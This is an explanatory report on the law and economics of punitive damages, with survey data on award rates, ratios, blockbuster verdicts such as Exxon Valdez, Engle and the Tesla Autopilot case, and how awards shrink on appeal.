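# Do punitive damages deter corporate risk-taking? The empirical evidence and what it implies for AI developers

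## What punitive damages are and how they are meant to deter companies

Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay on top of compensatory damages, to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. Compensatory damages, the ordinary remedy in an injury lawsuit, cover the plaintiff's losses, such as medical bills, lost wages or a burnt-down house. *The Determinants of State-Level Caps on Punitive Damages* (Miceli and Stone, 2010) describes the Ford Pinto case, a well-known American example. A California jury awarded $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $125 million in punitive damages for injuries caused by the car's defective design. The trial judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

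Carelessness alone does not usually justify punitive damages. If an engineer negligently miscalculates a load, the employer owes compensation, but courts reserve punitive damages for worse conduct. The Restatement (Second) of Torts (1979), an influential summary of American case law, describes it as outrageous conduct that springs from an "evil motive" or from "reckless indifference to the rights of others", a passage quoted by the US Supreme Court in *Smith v. Wade* (1983, FindLaw text). States' standards vary. According to Schmidt, Arizona once required only reckless indifference, but its supreme court later began to require an "evil mind", meaning an intent to injure or a deliberate choice to go on despite knowing of a substantial risk of significant harm. This stricter standard can protect a company that never looked into a hazard, because the company may have been recklessly indifferent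 to the hazard but can hardly have consciously disregarded it.

California's rules are a good guide to what a plaintiff has to prove against a company. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3945. Punitive Damages* (2025), the standard jury instruction for such cases, limits punitive damages to cases of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in knowing disregard of other people's safety, which means that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a heavier burden than the usual "more likely than not". An officer, a director or a "managing agent" (someone whose decisions ultimately determine corporate policy) must also have committed, authorized or knowingly approved the misconduct, so misconduct by a junior employee alone is not enough.

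Jurors set the amount without a formula, by weighing how reprehensible the conduct was, whether the award bears a reasonable relationship to the plaintiff's harm, and what sum would punish and discourage the defendant, given its finances. In some cases they may also count harm that could easily have happened but did not. The notes to the instruction cite a Supreme Court decision's example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and by chance breaks only a pair of glasses. But jurors may not punish the defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit.

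### The economic account

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, models a company that spends *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. If the company must pay *h* every time an accident happens, its own expected costs equal this total, so the level of care that maximizes its profits is also best for society. Punitive damages are then unnecessary, and if they push the company's expected payments above the expected harm, it spends too much on precautions.

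Companies do not always pay for the harm they cause. Miceli and Stone give three reasons: the victim may be unable to prove what caused the injury, a lawsuit may cost more than it would recover, and the injurer may hide its role. A company's expected liability, the probability of having to pay times the amount, is then smaller than the expected harm.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, based their influential rule on this gap. Total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer is held liable when it ought to be. If the harm is *h* and the probability is *q*, total damages are *h/q*. Of this, *h* is compensatory and the rest, *h*(1 − *q*)/*q*, is punitive. If the chance of liability is one in four, total damages should be four times the harm. *Deterrence and Damages* uses this example to illustrate what it calls the "multiplier principle". Where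 the injurer has no significant chance of escaping liability, Polinsky and Shavell would ordinarily award no punitive damages.

A hypothetical company runs a plant with a 5% chance each year of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. A precaution costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 2%. Only half of such accidents lead to liability.

| Yearly figures | Expected harm | Expected liability if total damages are $100 million | Expected liability if total damages are $200 million |
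|---|---|---|---|
| Without the precaution | $5 million | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| With the precaution | $2 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| Saving | $3 million | $1.5 million | $3 million |

The precaution prevents $3 million of expected harm for $2 million, so it is worth having. But with compensatory damages alone it saves the company only $1.5 million, and the company declines it. Dividing the harm by one half gives total damages of $200 million, half of them punitive. The saving in liability now matches the saving in harm, and the company buys the precaution. (A total of about $134 million would have been enough to tip this one decision. The full $200 million makes the company weigh every precaution correctly, including one that costs $2.9 million.)

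The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply that rule mainly to especially dangerous activities. Under the more common negligence rule, a company that took due care owes nothing. If due care means installing the precaution, doing so removes the whole $2.5 million of expected liability, so the company installs it without any threat of punitive damages. That incentive fails only when the chance of being held liable drops below 40%. Shavell points out that under negligence, damages can fall somewhat short of the harm and still produce the right level of care. The case for punitive damages as a correction is therefore weaker under negligence than the simple multiplication suggests, though it remains strong for harms that victims rarely trace to their source.

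Courts also depart from the rule in practice. Shavell would have a firm that dumps toxic waste at night pay punitive damages, and spare one that causes harm in a noticeable way. But the factors California gives its jurors do not include the probability of escaping liability. They do include trickery and deceit, which overlap with concealment, and the defendant's wealth, which has no place in the formula. The Supreme Court has also indicated that few awards will survive constitutional review if the punitive ratio, punitive damages divided by compensatory damages, goes much beyond single digits. The formula gives a ratio of nine when the chance of liability is one in ten, and higher ratios when the chance is lower, which is where, under the formula, punitive damages are needed most. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, concludes that the Court has all but rejected economic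 deterrence in favor of retribution, although the states remain free to pursue deterrence under their own law. Because the awards companies face were not designed to follow the economists' formula, a finding that they deter poorly would not refute the theory.

### Care and activity level

A company can reduce the harm it does by taking more care, which means doing the same thing more safely, or by lowering its activity level, which is roughly its output.

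Suppose that the plant in the example earns $3 million a year before the costs of care and liability. If the company had to pay for all the harm it did, its cheapest way to operate would be to install the precaution for $2 million and bear $2 million of expected liability. It would then lose $1 million a year, so it would do better to close the plant. If it is liable for only half of harms, it skips the precaution, expects to pay $2.5 million, and keeps the plant open for a profit of $500,000 a year, while causing $5 million of expected harm. Total damages of $200 million would lead the company to close the plant, which would eliminate the harm without the precaution being installed.

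Awards set by the rule close only plants that do more harm than they are worth, but larger awards close useful plants too. *The Social Costs of Punitive Damages Against Corporations* (Viscusi 1998), which Exxon helped to fund, argues that companies facing unpredictable awards often respond by leaving a market or keeping a risky new product off it. Accidents per head of population can therefore fall because companies became more careful or because they produced less, and researchers need a measure such as accidents per unit of output to tell which.

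### What has to hold for the threat to work

Punitive damages can change the decision about the plant only if an award is likely enough, and such awards are rare. Miceli and Stone cite a survey of American state courts in 1991 and 1992 in which plaintiffs received punitive damages in only 6% of the tort cases they won. If the company in the example expected a $100 million punitive award in 6% of the cases it lost, the precaution would save it an extra $90,000 a year, well short of the $500,000 needed to change its decision. Punitive damages also have an indirect effect, which is to make lawsuits more likely. A victim sues only if the expected recovery exceeds the cost of suing, so the prospect of a punitive award makes more suits worth filing. In Miceli and Stone's model, this also increases care.

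The award must also be large enough, and in principle a larger award can make up for a low chance of being imposed. At the same 6%, a punitive award of about $1.7 billion would restore the full incentive in the example. But the company must also pay it. A judge may cut the award, as in the Pinto case, or the company may not have the money. Shavell calls the latter the judgment-proof problem: a company with assets smaller than the harm it might do behaves as if its assets were all it could lose. If the firm that owns the plant is worth $80 million, the precaution saves it $1.2 million a year in expected liability, whether the threatened judgment is $100 million or $2 billion.

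Insurance can also shield a company from paying the award itself. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) show in *Economic Analysis of Law* that full coverage leaves the company's incentive to take care intact if the insurer can observe that care and adjusts the premium to match. An insurer that cannot see what precautions the company takes cannot adjust the premium in this way. Some states forbid insurance against punitive damages, and others allow it.

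The company must also be able to foresee the award when it makes the decision, which may be years before any accident. Even if juries awarded punitive damages completely at random, the awards would make accidents more expensive, provided that only companies that had accidents faced them. Viscusi therefore seems to go too far in arguing that such randomness would eliminate the link between a company's conduct and its expected costs. But random awards would not reward a company for behaving better than another that had the same accident. The extent to which real awards are random is disputed.

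Finally, the prospect of punitive damages must influence the people who make the decisions. Shareholders bear the cost of an award, and customers may bear part of it through higher prices. Polinsky and Shavell stress in their 1998 article that punitive damages against a corporation often do not lead to greater punishment of the employees responsible. They raise this as a problem for punishment, but it also affects deterrence. A plant manager who will be judged on this year's costs, and who may leave before any verdict, will change course only if someone more senior responds to the risk of an award by adjusting the budget, setting a rule or putting the manager's career at stake.

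### How researchers look for deterrence

Successful deterrence is hard to observe because an accident that a precaution prevented has no victim and no court file. Lawsuits are therefore a poor guide to whether deterrence works. Shavell points out that if the negligence rule worked perfectly, every company would take due care and no court would ever find one negligent. A state might have few punitive awards because the threat works well or because there is hardly any threat. Researchers have tried several ways to get around this problem.

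The simplest method is to count verdicts. Court records show how often punitive damages are awarded, how large they are, and how they compare with compensatory damages, which helps show whether the threat is likely, large and foreseeable. The records contain no information about safety, and they miss cases that settle before a verdict. In those cases, the possibility of a punitive award may raise the settlement amount, an effect known as the settlement shadow.

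Comparisons between states test deterrence more directly. Viscusi compared the four states that did not permit punitive damages (Michigan, Nebraska, New Hampshire and Washington) with the rest to see whether they had more toxic chemical accidents and other harms. But states also differ in many other ways, including income and the kinds of industry they have, and a researcher can adjust only for the differences that someone has measured.

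Before-and-after studies track a state through a change in its law, such as a statutory limit on punitive damages, usually with other states as a control group. This design accounts for differences between states that stay constant over time. But legislatures seldom change one rule at a time, and they may be responding to an existing trend in accidents or insurance premiums.

Other researchers study how a company's share price changes when someone sues it, or whether the company redesigns a product after losing. These studies can examine companies' decisions directly, but they are prone to selection bias because the companies that juries punish are not typical.

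A study can miss a real effect of punitive damages because accident counts vary by chance. Suppose a region averages 100 serious accidents a year. The count will often be ten higher or lower by chance. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance alone, which here means the count would have to rise to about 120. Now suppose the region abolishes punitive damages and the true average rises to 110. The count in any one year would have less than a one in five chance of reaching 120, so a study of that year would probably report no significant effect.

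A study's statistical power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. With 100 accidents, the power to detect a rise of a tenth is below 20%. With 10,000, the study would almost certainly detect it. Additional accidents help less if they all come from the same few states, because those states may differ from others in ways that also affect accidents. A comparison with only four states on one side can therefore include tens of thousands of accidents and still have little power to separate the effect of punitive damages from the effects of those other differences.

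## How often courts award punitive damages, and how much

The most complete count of American punitive awards comes from the Civil Justice Survey of State Courts, which the US Bureau of Justice Statistics ran with the National Center for State Courts. The survey covered trials that ended in 1992, 1996, 2001 and 2005. Coders worked from court clerks' files, so the count includes small, little-known cases as well as famous ones.

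In the first survey year, juries heard about 12,000 civil trials in the 75 most populous counties, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Civil Juries Award Punitive Damages in 6 Percent of Successful Suits* (1995). Plaintiffs won 52% of them, and 6% of the winners received punitive damages. *Punitive Damage Awards in Large Counties, 2001* (Cohen, 2005) reports 356 punitive awards among 6,504 plaintiff wins, including wins in bench trials, which a judge decides without a jury. For 2005 the bureau added smaller counties to make the sample national, and *Punitive Damage Awards in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen and Harbacek, 2011) reports 700 punitive awards among 14,359 plaintiff wins.

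| Year | Trials covered | Plaintiff wins | Wins with punitive damages | Median punitive award | Awards of $1 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Jury trials, 75 most populous counties | 5,990 | 364 (6%) | $63,000 (in 2001 dollars) | 12% |
| 2001 | Jury and bench trials, 75 most populous counties | 6,504 | 356 (5.5%) | $50,000 | 12% |
| 2005 | Jury and bench trials, national sample | 14,359 | 700 (5%) | $64,000 | 13% |

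These rates combine tort cases, which are suits over injury or damage, with contract cases. The 6% that Miceli and Stone cite for tort cases matches the 1992 figure for all civil jury trials. In tort jury trials alone, Cohen puts the 1992 rate at 4.2%, against 12.9% in contract trials. (Most states do not allow punitive damages for a mere breach of contract, so these contract cases also involve a wrong such as fraud.)

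The national totals are estimates. In 2005, the coders read the files of 7,682 trials in 46 large counties to represent about 10,800. For the rest of the country, they had only 1,190 trials from 110 smaller counties to represent about 16,100. Each of those 1,190 trials therefore counts almost 14 times, so a handful of punitive awards in small counties could noticeably change the national figure.

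### How often plaintiffs ask

In 2005 the coders recorded for the first time whether anyone had asked for punitive damages. *The Decision to Award Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Heise and colleagues, 2010) used this information to examine whether the low overall rate arose because juries usually refuse or because plaintiffs seldom ask. Plaintiffs had asked in about 10% of the trials they won, although colleagues of the researchers, some of them experienced teachers of civil procedure, had guessed that nearly every complaint would include a request, since adding one takes only a few words. When plaintiffs had asked and won, they received punitive damages 35.5% of the time, or 28.5% after weighting to give smaller counties their proper share. Eisenberg discloses that he had also analyzed the data for an expert report on behalf of a plaintiff's estate.

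Punitive damages are therefore rare largely because plaintiffs and their lawyers seldom request them. A lawyer who makes a weak request can lose the judge's good opinion and sometimes face a financial penalty. In at least seven states, plaintiffs cannot include a punitive damages claim in the initial complaint and must persuade a judge that it has merit before adding it. Plaintiffs asked for punitive damages in 2.6% of trials in states that banned, restricted or screened such claims, compared with 11.3% elsewhere.

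The 30% figure may understate juries' willingness to award punitive damages, because the coders counted any request they found in the file, even if a judge had dismissed it before the jury could consider it. Eisenberg and colleagues cite Vidmar and Rose's study of Florida cases from 1989 to 1998 in which juries did consider punitive damages. Those juries awarded them about 90% of the time. But the study relied on commercial verdict reports, which overrepresent plaintiffs' victories.

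About a third of winning plaintiffs who ask for punitive damages get them, though the bureau's figures for 2005 do not quite agree. Cohen and Harbacek report that 30% of the 1,761 winning plaintiffs who had asked for punitive damages received them. That makes about 530 awards, some 170 fewer than the 700 they count in total. The most likely explanation is that courts made the other awards without a recorded request. Cohen (2009), in *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005*, notes that statutes sometimes allow this and estimates that it happened in 58 tort trials. If it also explains the rest of the gap, it happened in roughly 110 contract trials. An earlier bureau report on the same survey, as summarized by the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2008), compared all 700 awards with the 1,823 trials in which someone had asked for punitive damages, which gives 38%.

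A company's risk of a punitive award depends on its conduct. Victims of ordinary careless accidents seldom have grounds to request punitive damages, so the 5% rate is, if anything, too high for those cases. When a company knowingly leaves a serious hazard in place, a request is much more likely, and if the company loses, the chance of a punitive award may be closer to one in three.

### Corporate safety cases

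Most of the trials in these surveys had little to do with companies' safety decisions. Car accidents made up nearly 60% of tort trials in 2005, and Cohen found that in two-thirds of those trials one individual was suing another. Eisenberg and colleagues' breakdown of the unweighted 2005 sample shows how much the rates differ by type of case.

| Type of case | Plaintiff wins | Wins in which someone had asked for punitive damages | Punitive awards among those wins |
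|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 1,778 | 3.7% | 13 of 64 |
| Premises liability (dangerous property) | 341 | 2.9% | 2 of 10 |
| Medical malpractice | 203 | 7.4% | 4 of 13 |
| Product liability, asbestos | 28 | 7.1% | 1 of 1 |
| Product liability, other | 39 | 2.6% | 0 of 1 |
| Intentional tort, such as assault | 128 | 32.0% | 25 of 38 |
| Fraud | 278 | 30.9% | 33 of 84 |
| Employment discrimination | 63 | 41.3% | 6 of 24 |
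| All cases, including types not listed | 4,546 | 10.2% | 159 of 448 |

(The last column leaves out a few cases with missing data.)

Intentional torts and fraud together account for more than a third of the punitive awards in this sample, while product liability accounts for just one award. The earlier surveys also found very few in product liability, the type of case that bears most directly on how safely companies design and make products. The bureau counted three among 142 plaintiff wins in 1992 and three among 70 in 2001. None of the three in 2001 exceeded $500,000, although the median compensatory award in those cases was $16.6 million. *Punitive Damages: Rare, Reasonable and Limited* (Center for Justice & Democracy, 2011), a fact sheet from a consumer advocacy group, cites a bureau figure of 7.7% for 1996.

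Vidmar and Holman (2010), in *The Frequency, Predictability, and Proportionality of Jury Awards of Punitive Damages*, audited the 2005 jury trials in the 46 large counties. A party requested punitive damages in 567 of about 6,400 trials, and juries awarded them in 131, or 23% of those with requests. This rate is lower than the 30% above because it includes plaintiffs who lost the whole case. Plaintiffs requested punitive damages in 19 of 169 product liability trials. Three of those plaintiffs won their cases, and one, in an asbestos case, received punitive damages. Juries made only one punitive award in 803 premises liability trials.

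Vidmar and Holman reasonably conclude from the data that juries do not routinely punish manufacturers. But the sample is too small to estimate the underlying risk precisely. Three awards in 70 plaintiff wins are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 12%, so the data don't show whether manufacturers that lose at trial face a lower rate of punitive awards than other defendants.

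When individuals sued businesses and won in 2005, they received punitive damages 7% of the time, and 33% of the time if they had sought them. The 7% rate was the highest that Cohen and Harbacek found for any pairing of plaintiff and defendant. Many such cases, however, concern money or employment. Of the 143 punitive awards against businesses in 2001, 78 came from contract trials and 63 from tort trials. The survey's "businesses" include banks, insurers and small firms, so not all 63 tort awards concern industrial safety.

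Vidmar and Holman go further and suggest that punitive damages often go to businesses suing other businesses. The surveys offer only limited support for this. In 2005, such cases had the lowest rate of punitive awards of any pairing of plaintiff and defendant types, 3%, and in 2001 they produced about 9% of all punitive awards.

Vidmar and Holman also collected about 400 verdict reports from nine states to see why requests for punitive damages fail. The reports contain details that the survey lacks, but they are not a random sample. An Arizona judge dismissed a punitive claim against Ford before trial. A Florida jury decided that a Ford vehicle was defective and awarded $61.2 million, none of it punitive. In another Florida case, over a death on a construction site, the parties privately settled the punitive claim and left the jury to decide the negligence claim. An Illinois nursing home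 settled for $2.8 million shortly after a judge ruled that the jury could hear the punitive claim, which may be an example of the settlement shadow. The survey would record no punitive award in any of these cases.

Juries sometimes award large punitive damages in safety cases. A boy in Miami was electrocuted while sheltering at a bus stop, and his father blamed faulty wiring. The jury awarded $4.1 million in compensatory damages and $61 million in punitive damages against the company that owned the shelter.

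### Typical awards and ratios

Most punitive awards are too small to matter much to a large company. *Judges, Juries, and Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Hannaford and colleagues, 2006) found that 60% of the awards in the surveys from 1992 to 2001 were below $100,000 and about 11% were $1 million or more. The average was still around $2.6 million because a few awards were very large. A 2001 award of $364.5 million in a commercial dispute made up about a quarter of all punitive damages in those surveys.

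Expected liability depends on the average award, so a company that relies on the median of about $60,000 will badly underestimate what it should expect to pay. But the average is hard to estimate from surveys like these, because including or missing one huge case changes it so much.

Punitive damages also make up a modest share of the money courts award in tort trials. Cohen had a breakdown of damages for about three-quarters of the tort trials that plaintiffs won in 2005. In those cases, punitive damages were nearly 10% of the total, so they added roughly one-ninth to compensatory damages. This would be a small increase in liability if it were spread evenly over all defendants who lose at trial, but a few defendants bear nearly all of it.

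Ratios of punitive to compensatory damages are usually low. Hannaford-Agor, LaFountain and Strickland (2005), in *Trial Trends and Implications for the Civil Justice System*, examined 598 cases with punitive awards from the first three surveys. In 364 of them the punitive damages were smaller than the compensatory damages, and in nearly 80% the ratio was 2 to 1 or less. The ratio exceeded 10 to 1 in only 31 cases, and the median compensatory award in those cases was $4,260.

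The 2005 data show the same pattern. Punitive damages were at most three times compensatory damages in 76% of the 632 trials with both. In the rest, the median compensatory award was about $22,000 and the median punitive award was $352,000. In Vidmar and Holman's audit, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages averaged 4.2 to 1 when compensatory damages were between $10,000 and $100,000, and 1 to 1 when they were at least $10 million. Of the 76 cases with compensatory damages of $100,000 or more, one had a ratio above 9 to 1.

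The median ratio across the first three surveys was 0.62, so a typical defendant who had to pay punitive damages faced total damages of 1.62 times the harm. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, that is the right amount if the chance of being held liable is about 62%. A ratio of 2 to 1 is right for a chance of one in three, and 9 to 1 for a chance of one in ten, but juries hardly ever award 9 to 1 when the loss is large. The rule also assumes that courts add punitive damages whenever they hold the defendant liable, but they do so in about one plaintiff win in twenty. Punitive damages of this size and frequency therefore fall far short of making up for low odds of liability, except perhaps where the defendant was already likely to be caught and punished.

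### The odds for a single lawsuit

About 4% of tort cases go to trial, plaintiffs win about half of those, and about 5% of winning plaintiffs receive punitive damages. Courts therefore award punitive damages in about one of every thousand tort cases (0.04 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.001).

The 5% in this calculation includes contract trials. Cohen counted 254 punitive awards among 8,763 plaintiff wins in tort trials, a rate of 2.9%. At that rate, the odds fall to about one in 1,700. Both estimates are averages dominated by car accidents, so they may not apply to a company planning for a serious industrial accident.

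Courts award punitive damages more often when compensatory damages are larger. Eisenberg and colleagues found that when plaintiffs won between $1 million and $10 million in compensatory damages, they had asked for punitive damages in 24% of cases and received them in 56% of those cases, which implies punitive damages in about 14% of wins. For compensatory damages of $10 million or more, the implied rate is about a quarter, though the sample contained only 43 such wins.

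These higher rates could change the decision in the earlier hypothetical plant example, where the company would install the precaution if it saved an additional $500,000 a year. If the company faced a one in four chance of a $100 million punitive award in each case it lost, the precaution would save an extra $375,000 a year, which is still too little. The company would install it once the chance reached one in three, roughly the rate for winning plaintiffs who request punitive damages. Its decision therefore depends on which of the published rates it believes applies to it.

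But the evidence on large losses comes mainly from financial disputes. Eisenberg and colleagues separate personal injury from other harm for only some types of case. In those types, 40 plaintiffs who had asked for punitive damages won at least $1 million in compensation, and only nine of them had sued over personal injury. The breakdown excludes product liability and medical malpractice because too few plaintiffs in those cases asked for punitive damages. So no one can use these figures to estimate the odds of a punitive award after a factory explosion.

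A company's chance of facing a punitive award also differs from the chance in a single lawsuit, because a defective product can lead to thousands of lawsuits. If each of 2,000 cases independently had a one in a thousand chance of a punitive award, the chance of at least one award would be about 86%. Real cases about the same product share evidence about what the company knew, so they are not independent, and the true figure could be much lower or higher.

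The calculation also leaves out victims who never sue, which reduces the threat, and the effect of possible punitive damages on settlements, which may increase it. Cohen and Harbacek had no information on that effect, although trials accounted for only about 3% of the civil cases that courts closed. The calculation also excludes changes to an award after the verdict. Commenting on the study of requests, Horvitz & Levy argue that the debate should be about whether punitive damages are an effective or necessary deterrent, not how rare they are. That is a fair objection to using rarity to defend the system, but rarity still matters for deterrence because it lowers expected liability.

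### Counts since 2005

The best national estimates of how often plaintiffs receive punitive damages are about twenty years old, because the last national survey covered 2005. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Civil Justice Survey of State Courts (CJSSC)* web page lists the survey as inactive. The National Center for State Courts' *Civil Justice Survey* page describes it as the only series of civil litigation data comparable across state courts.

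The number of trials in the 75 most populous counties fell by about half between 1992 and 2005, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Plaintiffs who won received punitive damages at a steady rate, so the number of awards fell too. Cohen counted 364 punitive awards from juries in those counties in 1992 and 260 in 2001.

More recent counts mostly concern "nuclear verdicts", an insurance industry term that usually means awards of $10 million or more. The Institute for Legal Reform's *2024 Nuclear Verdicts Study* (2024) found that about a quarter of these verdicts included punitive damages. The institute is an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that campaigns to limit such awards. The one-quarter share is close to the implied rate for the largest losses in 2005, but the two groups differ, since some verdicts reach $10 million only because of the punitive damages.

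Marathon, a consultancy, counted a record $25.6 billion in very large ("nuclear") verdicts against companies in 2025 (Risk & Insurance, *Nuclear Verdicts Against Companies Hit Record High in 2025, Topping $25.6 Billion*). In premises liability, the total rose from $134 million in five cases in 2024 to $602 million in 20 cases in 2025. Florida fell to tenth place in Marathon's ranking in 2024 but was prominent again in 2025, with $2.5 billion, according to Carrier Management (2026), another insurance trade publication. These totals combine compensatory and punitive damages, and they don't show how often courts award punitive damages because Marathon counts only the largest verdicts.

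Total damages have also risen in federal courts. The legal analytics company Lex Machina examined more than 73,000 federal cases and found that average awards in 2023 and 2024 were the highest on record, according to Risk & Insurance's *Federal Lawsuit Damages Hit Record Highs* (2025). This increase, too, could come from compensatory damages alone.

A further problem with updating the old surveys from commercial verdict reports is that the reports exaggerate the size of punitive awards. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues compared such reports with the 2001 survey in the same jurisdictions. The reports contained only about half of the jury trials, and their median punitive award was $138,000, compared with $75,000 in the survey. The share of winning plaintiffs with punitive damages was nearly the same, 5.3% compared with 5.1%, so verdict reports may still be a reasonable guide to how often juries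 award them.

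## The largest awards, and what defendants finally pay

The Civil Justice Survey contains almost none of the very large awards that raise the average most. Researchers call a punitive award of at least $100 million a blockbuster award. Del Rossi and Viscusi (2009), in *The Changing Landscape of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, found only one in the survey data they used. Researchers have had to compile their own lists to study the rest.

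### Counting the blockbusters

*The Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards* (Viscusi, 2004) found 64 blockbuster awards up to April 2004 by searching verdict databases, newspapers and Google. Two Harvard research programs funded the work. Juries made 61 of the awards. Fifteen came from California and 12 from Texas, but none came from New York, which has more than half of California's population. Thirty-four dated from 1999 to 2003, up from 19 in the previous five years and 11 before that.

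Some of this growth may appear only because the search missed early awards. Viscusi found no award of this size before 1985, but the Pinto jury awarded $125 million in 1978. If the search missed such a famous case, it probably missed other early ones. Inflation also contributes, because the threshold isn't adjusted for it. An award of $100 million in 2003 was worth about $58 million in 1985 dollars.

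Del Rossi and Viscusi extended the list to the end of 2008, by which time it had reached 100 awards. Half concerned purely financial losses, 40 injuries or deaths, and 10 environmental harm. Seven were against the perpetrators of violent crimes (one of them the Cuban government). Several of the plaintiffs in those seven cases were relatives of murder victims who wanted to stop the killer from profiting from a book or film, and none of the plaintiffs had collected anything. Excluding these cases, about 43 awards in 24 years concerned physical or environmental harm, fewer than two a year nationwide.

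The awards have a fat-tailed distribution, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, or bell curve. Viscusi and McMichael (2014), in *Shifting the Fat-Tailed Distribution of Blockbuster Punitive Damages Awards*, compare them to losses from natural disasters. The largest, $145 billion against the tobacco industry in Florida in 2000, is worth $181.3 billion in 2008 dollars. Removing it lowers the average of the 100 awards from $3.0 billion to $1.2 billion, and also removing the second largest, $28 billion to a single smoker in California, lowers the average to $827 million. Nearly three-quarters of all the awards were below $500 million. The median hardly changes when the two largest are removed, because it depends only on the awards in the middle of the list.

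Those two tobacco awards account for more than 70% of the money in the inventory, and courts threw out both. An average based on jury verdicts is therefore a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay.

### Verdicts in 2025 and 2026

Viscusi and McMichael noted in *Taming Blockbuster Punitive Damages* (2019) that blockbuster awards had become less frequent over the previous decade. But juries still make them. In March 2025 a Georgia jury awarded about $2.1 billion, $2 billion of it punitive, to a man who blamed his cancer on Roundup, a weedkiller made by Bayer's subsidiary Monsanto. In October 2025 a Los Angeles jury awarded $966 million against Johnson & Johnson, $950 million of it punitive, over a death that the family blamed on talc powder. Punitive damages were about 31 times compensatory damages in the first case and 59 times in the second, so both awards were obvious candidates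 for reduction.

The award against Tesla over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, has a much lower ratio. In April 2019 a driver in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his phone as his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury returned its verdict on August 1, 2025 (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). It found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

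The two compensatory sums add up to Tesla's one-third share of the compensation for the full harm, which is about $129 million. The punitive award is therefore 4.7 times what Tesla owes in compensation, but only about 1.6 times the full amount.

In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states backed Tesla, asking the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, about $128 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported in November 2026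 that Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict, 15 months after the jury delivered it and more than seven years after the crash.

The US Chamber of Commerce and an insurers' association filed a brief supporting Tesla. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that punitive damages encourage companies to make safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*. All three groups have a stake in the outcome, and their briefs are advocacy rather than evidence about deterrence.

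### From verdict to payment

A company that loses at trial can first ask the trial judge to cut the award or set it aside. It can then appeal, though it may have to post a bond to guarantee payment if the appeal fails. In an Illinois case over "light" cigarettes, the total award was $10.2 billion and the initial bond was $12 billion. The Illinois Supreme Court halved the bond and later overturned the award. At any stage the two sides can settle, often for a secret amount.

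The Exxon Valdez case went through nearly all of these stages. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled oil that ruined the livelihoods of thousands of people who fished there.

| Date | Decision | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| September 1994 | Federal jury's verdict | $5 billion |
| November 2001 | Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court, finds the award excessive | To be reduced |
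| December 2002 | Trial judge's first reduction | $4 billion |
| January 2004 | Trial judge reconsiders after a new Supreme Court ruling | $4.5 billion |
| December 2006 | Ninth Circuit's reduction | $2.5 billion |
| June 2008 | US Supreme Court's decision | $507.5 million |

(Del Rossi and Viscusi date the verdict to 1995.) The award went up in 2004 because of a dispute over how to measure the harm. The Supreme Court had just issued its single-digit guideline for the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The plaintiffs put compensatory damages at $517.2 million, and Exxon put them at $20.3 million. Viscusi reports that the judge chose $507 million, which made even the original $5 billion award less than ten times the harm.

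Four years later, in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker*, the Supreme Court limited the punitive damages to the amount of compensatory damages. This left Exxon owing about a tenth of what the jury had awarded, although interest dating back to 1996 nearly doubled that amount. The Court made this rule for maritime cases, but Del Rossi and Viscusi quote Justice Ginsburg asking whether it would one day impose the same ceiling on every state.

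The tobacco companies did better in *Engle*, the Florida case with the $145 billion award. The jury had set punitive damages for a whole class of smokers but compensatory damages, $12.7 million, only for the class representatives. In 2003 a Florida appeals court reversed the punitive award. It ruled that nobody could judge whether the award was reasonable until a jury had decided what the class had lost. Florida law also forbids punitive awards that would put a defendant out of business, and the court noted that even the plaintiffs' experts acknowledged this one would. The Florida Supreme Court agreed in 2006 that the award could not stand, but it let individual smokers use some of the jury's findings in their own lawsuits, and thousands sued.

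Viscusi's inventory and its update give the later history of several other awards.

| Case | Initial punitive award | After reduction or settlement | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bullock v. Philip Morris* (a smoker) | $28 billion | $28 million; an appeals court later ordered a new trial on the amount | 0.1% |
| *Boeken v. Philip Morris* (a smoker) | $3 billion | $100 million | 3% |
| *Motorola v. Uzan* (loan fraud) | $2.1 billion | $1 billion | 48% |
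| *Beckman Coulter v. Flextronics* (a business dispute) | $931 million | Settled for $23 million, of which about $20 million was punitive | 2% |
| *Romo v. Ford* (a vehicle rollover) | $290 million | $23.7 million | 8% |
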